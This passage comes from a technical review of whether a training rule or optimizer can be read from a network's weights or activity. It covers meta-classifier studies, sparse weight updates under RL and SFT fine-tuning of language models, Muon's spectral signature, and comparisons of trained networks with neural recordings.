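The norm of the weights is even more sensitive to noise. It depends on the average squared weight, which is about 0.0004 in the late layer at the start of training. Noise of 1 adds about 1 to that average, and the added amount varies between measurements by about $\sqrt{2/n}$, where $n$ is the number of weights measured. Even with all 2.4 million weights measured, this variation is 0.0009, about twice the average squared weight itself.

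The result therefore depends heavily on whether the researchers scaled the noise to each observable. The article from the Stanford AI Lab describes the noise only as Gaussian noise added to units, and the guide to the code that Nayebi and colleagues released doesn't mention any scaling. If they used the same absolute levels throughout, the weights were almost certain to do worse, and we can learn very little from the comparison about whether synapses or firing rates are better to measure. A fair comparison would set the noise to, say, half the spread of each observable. This can't be done with the released statistics, because adding noise to individual units requires the networks themselves.

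Scaling can't explain any advantage that activations have when the noise is zero. There the shared filters are a more likely cause.

### Noise that neurons share

The simulated noise was also independent from unit to unit, which makes it easy to average away. Kay, Prince and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling signal and noise in neural responses through generative modeling*, point out that variability in real recordings is typically correlated between neurons, and show that some of the correlation remains after averaging over repeated trials. If every pair of neurons has noise correlation $\rho$, the noise in their average has a standard deviation of

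$$s\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \rho\,\frac{n-1}{n}}$$

Even a correlation of 0.01 puts a floor under the error. In units of $s$:

| Neurons | Independent noise | Correlation of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.141 |
| 400 | 0.050 | 0.112 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.100 |

This partly supports the advice, since 400 neurons do nearly as well as 10,000. It also means that if an average over 400 neurons is too noisy, recording more neurons can't fix it. For example, if an animal is more alert on one day than another, many of its neurons may fire more, and the change could be mistaken for an effect of learning.

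More detailed statistics might avoid the floor. In *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026) analysed about 17,600 to 21,500 neurons in the primary visual cortex of each of five mice. They asked how precisely the neurons' activity distinguishes slightly different orientations of a striped pattern. The strongest shared noise grew in proportion to the number of neurons, but the information about orientation also kept growing, without limit in their extrapolation. In one mouse it grew roughly as $n^{0.52}$, so doubling the neurons would increase it by about 43%. A decoder can use that information by giving each neuron its own weight, which is impossible for a classifier that receives only a layer's mean or median.

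Some aggregate statistics can still be corrected for shared noise. The method of Kay and colleagues estimates the noise from differences between repeated trials and subtracts its contribution to the variances and correlations. In their simulated units, the signal has a variance of 1 and the noise a variance of 2. An average over four trials would therefore have a variance of 1.5, and subtracting the estimated noise contribution reduces it to about 1. The method doesn't improve the estimate of any single response, but classifying aggregate statistics doesn't require that.

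### What laboratories can record

Researchers can record several hundred neurons at once, but following the same ones throughout learning is harder. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Density-based longitudinal neuron tracking in high-density electrophysiological recordings*, recorded rats with Neuropixels probes, thin shafts with many closely spaced electrodes. In one rat, they recorded about 193 well-isolated units per session over 18 sessions. These belonged to 533 different neurons, of which only 56 appeared in every session. They implanted the probe after the rat had learned its first task, so the recordings cover new learning only in the nine sessions of training on a second task.

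Aggregate statistics don't strictly require recording the same neurons each time. Two separate samples of 193 neurons would estimate a change in average firing with an error of $\sqrt{2/193}$, or about a tenth, of the standard deviation across neurons. Following the same 56 neurons gives a smaller error if their firing rates in the two sessions correlate above about 0.7. *An adaptable, reusable, and light implant for chronic Neuropixels probes* reports following some units for months, but the share that could be matched fell as the time between recordings grew, and was only 50% for two recordings on the same day.

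Software that matches neurons across recordings by their activity would tend to keep the neurons that learning had changed least. Agarwal, Qiu and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *DeepUnitMatch* by using only the shape of each neuron's spikes, and they report reliable tracking across weeks. Huang and colleagues leave responses to task events out of their final matching step for the same reason, though they still give some weight to the timing of a neuron's spikes relative to one another.

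Imaging covers far more cells, but its measurements are slower and noisier. *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* (Peters, Hope and colleagues, 2026) tracked more than 110,000 neurons over 47 days in mice that ran through a maze. The neurons' preferences for places in the maze kept changing in all four cortical regions. This drift is a problem for widely spaced samples because it accumulates between them, along with the effects of learning.

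Drift should affect some statistics less than others. Peters and colleagues found the drift consistent with a rotation of the whole pattern of activity. A rotation can change the mean and the median but not the norm, which is the activation statistic that the random forest relied on most. The norm stays exactly the same only if one records the whole population. Drift may not always be so harmless. Pollak (2026), in *CORTEX-WIDE REPRESENTATIONAL DRIFT WITHIN DIFFERENT LAYERS*, reports robust drift at the population level, where many researchers had expected it to average out.

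Drift also depends on the stimulus. In *Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex*, Marks and Goard (2021) found that responses to natural films drifted over weeks while responses to simple gratings stayed stable. Spike timing may be steadier than firing rates. Rice University's *‘Rhythm beats volume’* describes 15 days of recordings from mouse visual cortex in which firing rates looked unreliable but the temporal code stayed stable. The units in the 1,056 artificial networks have no spike times, so their activations correspond to firing rates, the less stable measure.

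Synapse imaging has changed most since 2020. *Visualizing synaptic plasticity in vivo by large-scale imaging of endogenous AMPA receptors* introduced a line of mice with fluorescent receptors at their excitatory synapses, and software that detects hundreds of thousands of these synapses. Kumar, Coste and colleagues (2026), in *A Space-Time Hidden Markov Model for In Vivo NanoScale Synaptic Plasticity Tracking*, reconstructed the histories of 74,000 synapses over two weeks and followed 18,000 of them in at least seven of eight sessions. Kamacioglu (2024), in *Imaging collective synaptic dynamics in the mouse auditory cortex during learning*, describes imaging more than a million synapses in one mouse, in 12 sessions over 11 days. The study uses the same schedule for mice in stable conditions and mice that learn to associate sounds with events, so the first group provides a baseline for changes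 unrelated to the learning.

Averaging over 18,000 synapses instead of 1,000 reduces independent noise about fourfold, but it doesn't reduce the effect of brightness changes that affect a whole session. *Bayesian In Vivo Tracking of Synapses using Joint Poisson Deconvolution* (2026) lists dim images, tissue movement between days, and blurring between neighbouring synapses as further difficulties. In its simulations, the correlation between estimated and true values fell from about 0.98 with two synapses in an image to between 0.6 and 0.7 with eight.

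Standard detection software can also detect bright synapses more readily than dim ones, which would distort the median weight, the statistic that mattered most to the random forest. If the software missed the dimmest 20% of synapses, the median of the rest would be the 60th percentile of all synapses. The fluorescent receptors mark only excitatory synapses, whose strengths are all positive, but the median in the artificial networks covered positive and negative weights together. Images of excitatory synapses alone therefore can't provide that median.

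## Reading the training method from a finished network

Someone who downloads a trained network usually gets one set of weights, without earlier checkpoints and often without the starting weights. Nayebi and colleagues gave their classifiers earlier checkpoints, and the Gaussian test of Pogodin and colleagues requires the starting weights. There is still reason to expect a trace of the training method in the final weights, because different optimizers settle on different solutions to the same problem. Researchers have looked for this trace in small image networks and, since 2025, in language models.

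### Sixteen thousand small networks

Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying the classifier*, trained about 16,000 small convolutional image networks, with 20,000 to 390,000 weights, and saved 20 snapshots of each, for a total of 320,000. They randomly chose each network's image dataset (from five), optimizer (Adam, SGDM or RMSProp), method of setting the starting weights (from four), activation function, batch size and learning rate. RMSProp scales each weight's step much as Adam does but doesn't smooth the gradient. About 13,000 of the networks also had a random architecture, and the other 3,000 all had the same one.

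Unlike in the collection of Nayebi and colleagues, the learning rates for every optimizer came from the same range, 0.0002 to 0.005, so the rate can't be used to identify the optimizer. But all 16,000 networks minimised the same loss, cross-entropy, so the collection can't be used to test whether traces of the optimizer remain detectable when the loss changes.

The researchers then trained meta-classifiers, each of which predicts one setting from a network's weights. For the networks with a shared architecture, they compared a deep meta-classifier that reads all 92,868 weights as one long list with a linear SVM that sees only 480 statistics. These are the mean, variance, skew and five percentiles of each type of weight in each layer, and the same eight numbers for the gradient along the list, which is roughly the difference between neighbouring weights. The deep classifier predicted every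 setting fairly well except the batch size. The SVM came close to it, especially for the optimizer, the dataset and the activation function. (The study shows these accuracies only as charts; later work gives figures for the optimizer.)

The linear result looks better than that of Nayebi and colleagues, whose SVM mislabelled nearly half of its test layers. The shared architecture probably explains much of the difference, because one threshold can then suit every network. When Eilertsen and colleagues mixed architectures and gave linear SVMs statistics from an arbitrary stretch of 5,000 consecutive weights, on average about 5% of a network, the SVMs did poorly. Deep meta-classifiers still did far better than guessing. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of weights, over a range from 100 to 20,000.

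In these short stretches, the weight initialization method left the strongest mark, followed by the activation function and the optimizer. The initialization's mark faded fastest in the first and last layers, whose weights evidently move furthest from their starting values. The optimizer's mark was about equally strong at every depth, except for a peak near the first layers.

### Why the biases gave the optimizer away

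The SVM relied mostly on the biases of the convolutional layers to identify the optimizer. A bias is a constant that a unit adds to its weighted sum. Eilertsen and colleagues conclude that most of the difference between optimizers is in these biases.

Their set-up suggests a rather mundane reason. Every layer in these networks is followed by batch normalisation, which subtracts each unit's average over the batch. Any constant added just before that step cancels out, so the bias has no effect on the loss and its true gradient is zero. On a computer, the gradient is instead a tiny rounding error. Suppose that error is about $10^{-8}$ with a random sign, the learning rate is 0.001 and training lasts 10,000 steps. With a momentum of 0.95, SGDM multiplies each error by 20 in the long run, and random errors add up in proportion to the square root of the number of steps, so the bias ends up about

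$$0.001 \times 20 \times 10^{-8} \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 2 \times 10^{-8}$$

from zero, where all the biases started. Adam divides each error by its own typical size plus $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, which gives about one half, and the bias ends up about $0.001 \times 0.5 \times 100 = 0.05$ from zero. That is over a million times as far. A linear classifier could hardly miss it.

If this is right, the most visible trace of the optimizer is a by-product of redundant parameters and computer arithmetic, and it would have no counterpart in a brain. But in a preliminary experiment on about 4,000 other networks, Eilertsen and colleagues deleted the biases and batch-normalisation parameters before running the deep meta-classifiers, and accuracy barely changed. So the ordinary weights also contain plenty of evidence about the optimizer, though detecting it seems to require a more flexible classifier.

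The way the researchers selected networks may also have introduced a confound. They discarded every network that failed to learn, based on a test accuracy threshold for each dataset. Adam and RMSProp coped much better than SGDM with poor starting weights, so the surviving SGDM networks probably had good starting weights more often than the other survivors. The researchers balanced the number of networks per optimizer but not the combinations of optimizer and starting weights. A meta-classifier could therefore gain some accuracy by recognising the starting weights, which leave the strongest mark, and guessing the optimizer from them.

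### The random seed as a shortcut

Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth (2021), in *Self-Supervised Representation Learning on Neural Network Weights for Model Characteristic Prediction*, give exact figures for the optimizer. They trained a transformer to compress a network's weights into a short code, without using any information about how the network had been trained. The transformer had to rebuild the weights from the code and produce similar codes for altered copies of the same network. One alteration reordered the units within a layer, along with their connections, which changes the order of the weights but not what the network computes.

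A linear classifier then predicted the optimizer from the raw weights, from layer statistics (means, variances and quantiles) or from the learned code. The networks came from an existing collection and all had the same architecture, with 4,970 weights. The table gives the percentage of networks that the classifier labelled correctly.

| Networks trained on | Raw weights | Layer statistics | Learned code |
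|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 76.7 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 79.9 | 67.4 | 73.0 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 74.0 | 65.5 | 71.0 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 72.5 | 68.2 | 72.3 |

The raw weights did best, which is surprising because the learned code was better at predicting most other properties, such as the learning rate. Schürholt and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in the collection, whose creators used one fixed random seed. Networks with the same seed and initialization method start from identical weights, so a classifier can learn to recognise those weights.

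To measure the effect of the seed, the researchers trained new collections of networks on MNIST with fixed or random seeds and tried to predict how each network had been initialized. A classifier using the raw weights was right 87.7% of the time with a fixed seed and 38.3% with random seeds. Accuracy fell much less with layer statistics, from 63.3% to 56.1%. This comparison didn't cover the optimizer, but a classifier that has learned the starting weights can also use the direction each weight moved, so the raw-weight accuracies in the table above are probably too high. The layer statistics are a safer guide, and classifiers using them identified the optimizer about two-thirds of the time.

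The same shortcut could have helped the classifiers of Nayebi and colleagues, since their collection used only two seeds for the starting weights. The effect is probably smaller, because their classifiers used aggregate statistics, which were much less affected by random seeds here.

### Inferring the optimizer from outputs

Many networks can be queried only through a service, which hides their weights. In *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks*, Oh, Augustin and colleagues (2017) tested how much can be inferred about the training of such networks. They trained 10,000 networks to recognise handwritten digits, varying 12 properties, including the optimizer (SGD, Adam or RMSProp), and kept those with at least 98% accuracy. They then trained a classifier on the outputs of 5,000 of the networks for the same 100 images, and tested it on 1,000 other networks. The table shows how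 often the classifier identified the right optimizer. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time.

| Images | What each network returns | Correct optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ordinary | probability of every digit | 71.8% |
| 100 ordinary | ranking of the digits | 65.3% |
| 100 ordinary | least likely digit | 53.6% |
| 100 ordinary | most likely digit | 36.1% |
| 1 crafted | most likely digit | 45.7% |
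| 100 crafted | probability of every digit | 79.3% |

To craft the images, the researchers left the digit networks unchanged and adjusted an image's pixels until networks trained with one optimizer tended to classify it as one digit and networks trained with another optimizer tended to classify it as a different digit. This method worked very well for other properties. For example, a single crafted image correctly revealed 94.8% of the time whether a network used max-pooling, a step that keeps only the largest of neighbouring responses.

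A network's top answer to an ordinary image gives almost no evidence about the optimizer, because nearly all of these networks get it right. The digit a network ranks least likely has no right answer, so the networks can differ on it. This weakens the case for inferring an animal's learning rule from its decisions, an approach suggested by one of Nayebi and colleagues' reviewers, because an animal and a network that have both mastered a task will mostly make the same decisions. The result also counts against the idea that classifiers detect only how well each network performs, since all of these networks perform about equally well.

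These accuracies may still overstate how well the method works. Oh and colleagues trained every network with a learning rate of 0.1, a hundred times Adam's default. Using one rate for all three optimizers prevents a classifier from telling them apart by their learning rates, but few engineers would use Adam at that rate, and the resulting networks may be unusually easy to recognise.

### Unfamiliar networks

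None of the accuracies so far come from a test on a kind of network that the classifier had never seen. Eilertsen and colleagues mixed many architectures, but drew their test networks from the same mixture, and they list larger designs such as ResNets as future work. Oh and colleagues came closest. They trained their classifier only on networks with two or three convolutional layers and two or three fully connected ones, and tested it on networks with four of each. They measured how much of its advantage over guessing it kept:

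$$\frac{\text{accuracy on deeper networks} - \text{chance}}{\text{accuracy on familiar networks} - \text{chance}}$$

The figure was 80.7% with crafted images and 77.1% with ordinary images. These are averages over the properties that the test could still score, and the study doesn't report the optimizer separately. If the optimizer followed the average, the accuracy of identifying it with crafted images would fall from 79.3% to about 70%. This is encouraging, although adding one layer of each type to a digit network hardly makes it a new family of network.

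In another test, Oh and colleagues left all the RMSProp networks out of the classifier's training data and then tested it on them, but they scored only its predictions of properties other than the optimizer. The test therefore doesn't show whether the classifier would label an unfamiliar optimizer "SGD" or "Adam", or how confidently.

Schürholt and colleagues' results suggest that a predictor trained on networks for one task may do worse on networks for another. They trained a predictor of the generalization gap (how much worse a network does on new data than on its training data) on networks for one dataset and tested it on networks for others. With the learned codes, the rank correlation between predicted and true values was 0.35 to 0.56 on the original dataset and −0.04 to 0.39 on the others. Predictions of the optimizer might transfer better, but their main results don't include that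 test.

### Fine-tuning a language model

For language models, the practical question is usually how somebody changed an existing model. Developers first train a base model to predict text and then fine-tune it. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce answers that come from people or from another model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model typically writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, write the two losses side by side:

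$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{data}}\,[\log \pi(y \mid x)], \qquad L_{\text{RL}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[A(x,y)\, \log \pi(y \mid x)]$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and $A$ is the answer's score compared with the average. SFT and RL differ in where the answers come from and how much each one counts. Both normally use backpropagation and a variant of Adam, so in the sense used here they are the same learning rule applied to different losses and data. A trace that separates them reflects differences in loss and data.

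The training method does seem to leave a trace in the weights. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) counted the weights that stayed the same between published models and the models they were trained from. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning (RL), compared with only 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The weights changed by RL were spread over nearly all the layers, and the matrices of changes had almost full rank, meaning the changes were not limited to a few directions.

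The exact percentages depend on what counts as unchanged, and for some models the effect is large. Mukherjee and colleagues ignored differences up to 0.00001. With that tolerance, 96.0% of weights were unchanged in one 7-billion-weight model trained with an RL method called KTO, but with a much stricter one the share was 71.8%. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a test that scales with the size of each weight and amounts to exact equality of the stored numbers. They still found a gap between SFT and RL, though a smaller one, with 0.6% to 18.8% of weights unchanged after SFT and 36% to 92% after RL.

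All 15 comparisons in Zhu and colleagues' main table involve models based on Qwen, a family of open models from Alibaba. A classifier that labels a model "RL" if more than about 25% of its weights are unchanged, and "SFT" otherwise, would make no mistakes on that table. Neither team trained a classifier, but Mukherjee and colleagues report six other cases on which we can try this one.

| Model | Method | Were the answers typical of the model? | Unchanged weights |
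|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SFT on its own correct answers | yes | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | the same, in repeated rounds | yes | 69.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | no | 6.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | no | 6.8% |
| Zephyr-7B | DPO | no | 7.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO after SFT on similar data | yes | 81.4% |

DPO learns from pairs of better and worse answers collected in advance, and both teams count it as RL. The threshold gets four of the six cases wrong, labeling both Qwen models trained on their own answers "RL" and two of the three DPO models "SFT". But it separates the third column perfectly, so it detects whether the model learned from answers it was already likely to give.

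Most RL trains a model on its own outputs, unlike most SFT, which is why the two usually look so different. The source of the data is therefore a confound, as the learning rate was for the rules Nayebi and colleagues studied. Testing on an unfamiliar model family wouldn't reveal the problem if its developers followed the usual recipes. The test has to include unusual combinations, such as SFT on the model's own outputs.

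### Data, step size or number format

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that training on data close to the model's own distribution is a primary reason why so few weights change. They also tested two other possible causes, a penalty for moving away from the starting model and the clipping of large gradients. Both made almost no difference (with the penalty, 69.8% of weights were unchanged, and without it, 68.8%). They estimated that 72% of the weights in one training run never received an update.

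In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) trace the unchanged weights to the number format. Language models usually store weights in bfloat16, which keeps only two to three significant digits, so a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight disappears in rounding. A weight of 0.02 therefore has to move by about 0.00008 before its stored value changes. With a learning rate of 0.000003, typical for RL, one Adam step moves it by about 0.000003, so it takes around 26 steps in the same direction. A weight of 0.0005 can change in a single step.

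They measured the gradients directly in models from three families. At each step, about 99% of weights had a nonzero gradient, but about 99% also kept the same bfloat16 value. The share of unchanged values is higher than in the earlier studies because it covers single steps rather than whole training runs. Training software usually keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which the small steps accumulate. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) likewise describes an update that can change nearly every weight in the precise copy while about 99% of the bfloat16 values stay the same.

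In the most direct test, Shenfeld and colleagues (*RL's Razor*) repeated their RL training in the more precise float32 format. The model performed identically, and none of the sparsity remained. Zhu and colleagues instead raised the learning rate, and most of the sparsity disappeared. These results settle part of the dispute by showing that the weights that appear untouched did receive updates that rounding erased.

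Rounding can't explain the difference between SFT and RL because developers use bfloat16 for both. Something must make the changes smaller under RL. Miahi and Belilovsky argue that the main cause is the learning rate, which developers set lower for RL than for SFT because RL becomes unstable at high rates (above about 0.000005 in their experiments). That would explain most published models, but it doesn't obviously explain the six cases in the table, where the source of the answers predicts the result for both SFT and DPO. However, Mukherjee and colleagues took some of their models from public releases, so learning rates may well differ between the rows.

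The two explanations are compatible. Adam largely cancels the size of the gradient, so answers that the model already finds likely can't produce small steps just by making the gradients small. But they could produce gradients that keep changing sign, so that successive steps undo each other. Training on both kinds of answers at each of several learning rates, with everything stored in float32, would show how much the answers and the learning rate each contribute. Until someone runs that experiment, the share of unchanged weights is best read as a sign of small net movement, whatever its cause.

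### Where the changes fall

Zhu and colleagues think the unchanged weights are a side effect of RL's tendency to change certain parts of a model. They compared five RL runs that started from one model but used different data and algorithms. For each pair of runs, they divided the number of weights that changed in both by the number that changed in either. In one block of layers, this ratio was between 0.55 and 0.60, while random changes would have given 0.37 to 0.47. RL also changed small weights more often than chance would predict, and "principal" weights less often. Principal weights are the largest weights in a simplified version of the matrix, built from its strongest directions.

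Rounding alone would produce much of this pattern. A small weight needs only a small change to survive rounding, and the small weights are in the same places in every run that starts from the same model. Principal weights tend to be large, so rounding is more likely to erase a change of the same size. Zhu and colleagues correctly reply that precision can't fully explain the pattern, because the training software accumulates changes in float32, but their comparison still uses the rounded weights.

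Their most interesting test has the same weakness. They rotated some of a model's matrices without changing its outputs, then ran RL again. The overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in the rotated layers but stayed high in the others. They take this as causal evidence that the original model's structure influences the updates. But rotation also changes which individual weights are small, so rounding would produce the same result. Repeating the test with float32 weights would separate the two explanations.

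*Sparsity Curse* (2026) finds that the weight changes from different RL runs, unlike those from SFT runs, don't converge on common principal directions. This can be consistent with the shared pattern, because two runs may change the same small weights by unrelated amounts. It also suggests that comparing several models fine-tuned from one base could help identify the training method, since SFT models would resemble each other in the direction of their weight changes and RL models mainly in which weights changed.

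The better evidence from Zhu and colleagues concerns whole matrices. They measured how far the strongest directions of each matrix had rotated and how much its singular values had changed. Both changed very little under RL and much more under SFT, including in a pair of models that started from the same base and reached similar mathematical performance. Rounding matters less here. The total size of the change still does, because no singular value can change by more than the largest singular value of the update:

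$$|\sigma_k(W_{\text{after}}) - \sigma_k(W_{\text{before}})| \;\le\; \|W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}}\|_2$$

Any method that moves the weights only slightly will leave the spectrum nearly unchanged. To show that RL moves the weights in characteristic directions, one would have to compare it with SFT at the same total distance from the base model.

Comparing models by their behaviour gives yet another grouping of training methods. Shenfeld and colleagues measured how much a model forgets of its earlier abilities when it learns a new task. RL models and models that learned only from their own correct answers forgot less than SFT models. SimPO, which learns from fixed pairs of answers as DPO does, behaved like SFT. But the SimPO models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined had most of their weights unchanged, as RL models do, so an investigator would group SimPO with SFT based on forgetting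 but with RL based on unchanged weights.

In a small experiment with image networks, Shenfeld and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train one network on the outputs of another that had been trained with reinforcement learning. Both networks reached the same balance of new learning and forgetting, so the training method can't be identified from that balance.

Every measure of how fine-tuning changed the weights, including a count of how many changed, also needs the base model for comparison. Developers of open models often release it.

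### AdamW and Muon

The choice between AdamW and Muon is a difference in the learning rule proper, and it may be visible without any earlier weights. Muon gives all the directions of an update equal strength, so one would expect it to produce matrices in which no direction dominates. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* measures this with the stable rank, which for singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ is

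$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

A matrix with 100 equal singular values has a stable rank of 100. If one of them is 10 and the other 99 are 1, the stable rank is 1.99. In small language models, the matrices that control attention (how a model weighs earlier words) had a higher stable rank throughout training with Muon than with Adam. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports similarly even singular values under Muon, whatever the random starting weights. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) reports the same difference between Muon and Adam in the finished weights of a language model with half a billion parameters.

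That makes the stable rank a promising statistic for a classifier. It needs only one snapshot, and it is clearly connected to how Muon works, unlike the median weight that mattered most to Nayebi and colleagues' random forest. But it may not carry over to other tasks. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026) trained a small language model and a matched image transformer with both Muon and AdamW. Muon preserved the stable rank better in the language model, but AdamW preserved it better in the image model. A classifier that learned to associate a high stable rank with Muon from language models could then mistake each optimizer for the other in image models. So something like the hypothetical case of Adam and the median weight does seem to happen.

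Activations may be more consistent, though scale is a problem. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) measured the effective rank of the features in each layer (roughly the number of directions the activations use) and averaged it over 12 layers.

| Model | Adam | SGD | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (language) | 11.12 | not reported | 16.00 |
| ViT-S (images) | 1.86 | 3.39 | 6.88 |

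Muon has the highest value in both models. But its value in the image model is well below Adam's in the language model, so no single threshold separates the optimizers in both. A classifier would also need the type of model as an input.

According to *Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026), AdamW differs from Muon mainly in building structure in the weights more slowly. Someone who has only one snapshot of a network and doesn't know how long it was trained could therefore mistake a difference in how far training had progressed for a difference in optimizer.

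The same work also tested versions of Muon that equalise only some of the directions in each update. Shrinking the largest singular values keeps the spectrum of the weights flat but contributes little to how well the model learns. A version that left the few largest unchanged and equalised the rest did nearly as well as full Muon. An engineer could therefore keep most of Muon's benefit without the flat spectrum, and a classifier that relied on the spectrum might well misclassify the resulting model as trained with AdamW.

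## Comparing networks trained by different rules with brain recordings

Most recordings of brain activity come from animals that have already learned their task. Like a downloaded network, such a recording is a single snapshot, but it contains only activity, not weights. The brain's learning rule is unknown, so recordings can't be labelled with it, and researchers usually skip the classifier and compare activity directly. They train one architecture with several rules, give the trained networks the same task or images as the animal, and measure how closely each network's activity resembles the recording. If one rule clearly gave the best match, that would be some evidence that the brain uses a similar rule. An advantage of this method is that it can use existing recordings.

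Kunin and colleagues made this comparison using recordings from 256 sites in two monkeys. The sites were in V4 and inferior temporal cortex (IT), a middle and a late stage of visual processing. The monkeys saw 5,120 images of objects, each about 50 times, and the researchers averaged the responses over repetitions and over the period from 70 to 170 milliseconds after the image appeared. They then fitted a regression to predict each site's response from 25 combinations of a ResNet-18's activations, and scored it by the correlation between predicted and real responses on the quarter of the images left out of the fit.

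Networks trained with backpropagation, local rules such as information alignment (IA) and non-local rules all scored about the same in both areas. Only the network trained with feedback alignment (FA), which had learned the task very poorly, scored lower. Kunin and colleagues suggest that a well-trained network's responses may depend relatively little on the rule that trained it.

That conclusion is limited because most of these rules, like IA, come to resemble backpropagation as their backward weights align with the forward ones. The two non-local rules reached 69.8% and 70.0% accuracy on ImageNet with this architecture, compared with 70.1% for backpropagation. The comparison therefore didn't include a rule that learns well but works very differently from backpropagation. Regression is also a lenient test, since it can rescale and mix a network's activations to fit the brain recordings.

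### Two stricter measures

Procrustes distance allows less adjustment. Put a network's activity in a matrix $X$, with one row for each moment of each experimental condition and one column for each unit, and put the recorded activity in a matrix $Y$ with the same rows. After subtracting the mean of every column, the distance is

$$\theta(X, Y) = \min_{Q} \arccos \frac{\langle X,\, YQ \rangle}{\|X\|\,\|Y\|}$$

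where $\langle A, B \rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and $Q$ can be any rotation or reflection. The rotation is there because no particular unit in the network corresponds to any particular neuron. Dividing by the two norms removes overall scale. The distance is 0 when the two sets of activity have exactly the same shape and $\pi/2$, about 1.57, when they have nothing in common.

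Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids matching units altogether. It asks which stimuli produce similar patterns of activity. If $x_i$ is the pattern across all units for image $i$, the dissimilarity of two images is

$$d_{ij} = 1 - \mathrm{corr}(x_i, x_j)$$

and the same formula gives a dissimilarity for each pair of images in the brain. The score is Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$ between the two lists of dissimilarities, so it depends only on their order. With 720 images, each list has 258,840 entries.

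### E-prop against backpropagation through time

Liu, Yang and Cueva (2025), in *Can Biologically Plausible Temporal Credit Assignment Rules Match BPTT for Neural Similarity?*, applied Procrustes distance to recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another over time. The state $h$ of their units follows

$$h_{t+1} = \beta h_t + (1-\beta)\big(W f(h_t) + W_x x_t\big)$$

where $x_t$ is the input, $f$ is a nonlinear function and $\beta$ sets how slowly the activity fades. The usual way to train such a network is backpropagation through time (BPTT), which treats every time step as a layer and sends errors back through all of them. A change in the weight $W_{ij}$ from unit $j$ to unit $i$ affects unit $i$, then every unit that $i$ connects to, and so on. BPTT follows all of these effects, so a synapse that used it would need to know weights throughout the network.

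E-prop keeps only the effect on unit $i$ itself. Each synapse maintains a running record known as an eligibility trace. Leaving out any connection from a unit to itself, the trace and the weight change are

$$e_{ij,t} = \beta\, e_{ij,t-1} + (1-\beta)\, f(h_{j,t-1}), \qquad \Delta W_{ij} = -\eta \sum_t \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_{i,t}}\, e_{ij,t}$$

The trace is a fading record of the sending unit's activity. With $\beta = 0.9$, activity from ten steps earlier still counts for about a third as much as the latest. The derivative of the loss $L$ is a signal from outside the synapse, which a brain might deliver with a chemical such as dopamine. E-prop leaves out part of the gradient, which changes the direction of the update. Liu and colleagues trained with Adam by default, so their main comparison doesn't mix differences in error routes with differences in step-size methods, as the classifier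 experiment did.

One dataset came from the motor and premotor cortex of a monkey reaching through 27 mazes, and the networks had to reproduce the activity of seven of the monkey's muscles. The other dataset came from monkeys making decisions about visual stimuli. The researchers measured accuracy and distance throughout training so that they could compare networks at equal accuracy, even though e-prop learns more slowly. The table gives distances from the reaching data at an accuracy of about 0.8 (where 1 is perfect). Initial gain is a number that multiplies the starting weights.

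| Initial gain | BPTT | E-prop | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.461 | 0.461 | 0.565 |
| 0.5 | 0.423 | 0.437 | 0.529 |
| 1 | 0.398 | 0.407 | 0.467 |
| 1.5 | 0.428 | 0.432 | 0.508 |

The distances for e-prop and BPTT differ by at most 0.014 in any row, while changing the gain moves BPTT's distance by up to 0.063. None of the differences between the rules is statistically significant, but with only four random seeds per condition, the tests could easily miss a small difference. E-prop is never closer to the data than BPTT, and their error bars seem not to overlap when accuracy on the reaching task is near perfect. The difference may well be real, but it would be of little use to someone who didn't know the brain's starting weights, since e-prop with a gain of 1 is closer to the data than BPTT with a gain of 1.5. Liu and colleagues report that the architecture can also matter more than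 the rule.

Two other similarity measures, CCA and CKA, gave nearly identical scores for the two rules. After training, the eigenvalues of the recurrent weights also looked more alike between networks with the same starting gain but different rules than between networks with the same rule but different starting gains.

As a baseline for these distances, the researchers compared two groups of recorded neurons from the same animal. On the reaching data, the distance between the two groups was 0.373, compared with 0.406 for BPTT, 0.411 for e-prop and 0.498 for untrained networks. (This comparison used fewer units, so the numbers differ slightly from the table.) Training with BPTT therefore closed about 74% of the gap between the untrained networks' distance and this baseline, and e-prop closed about 70%. On the decision data, the figures are 82% and 76%.

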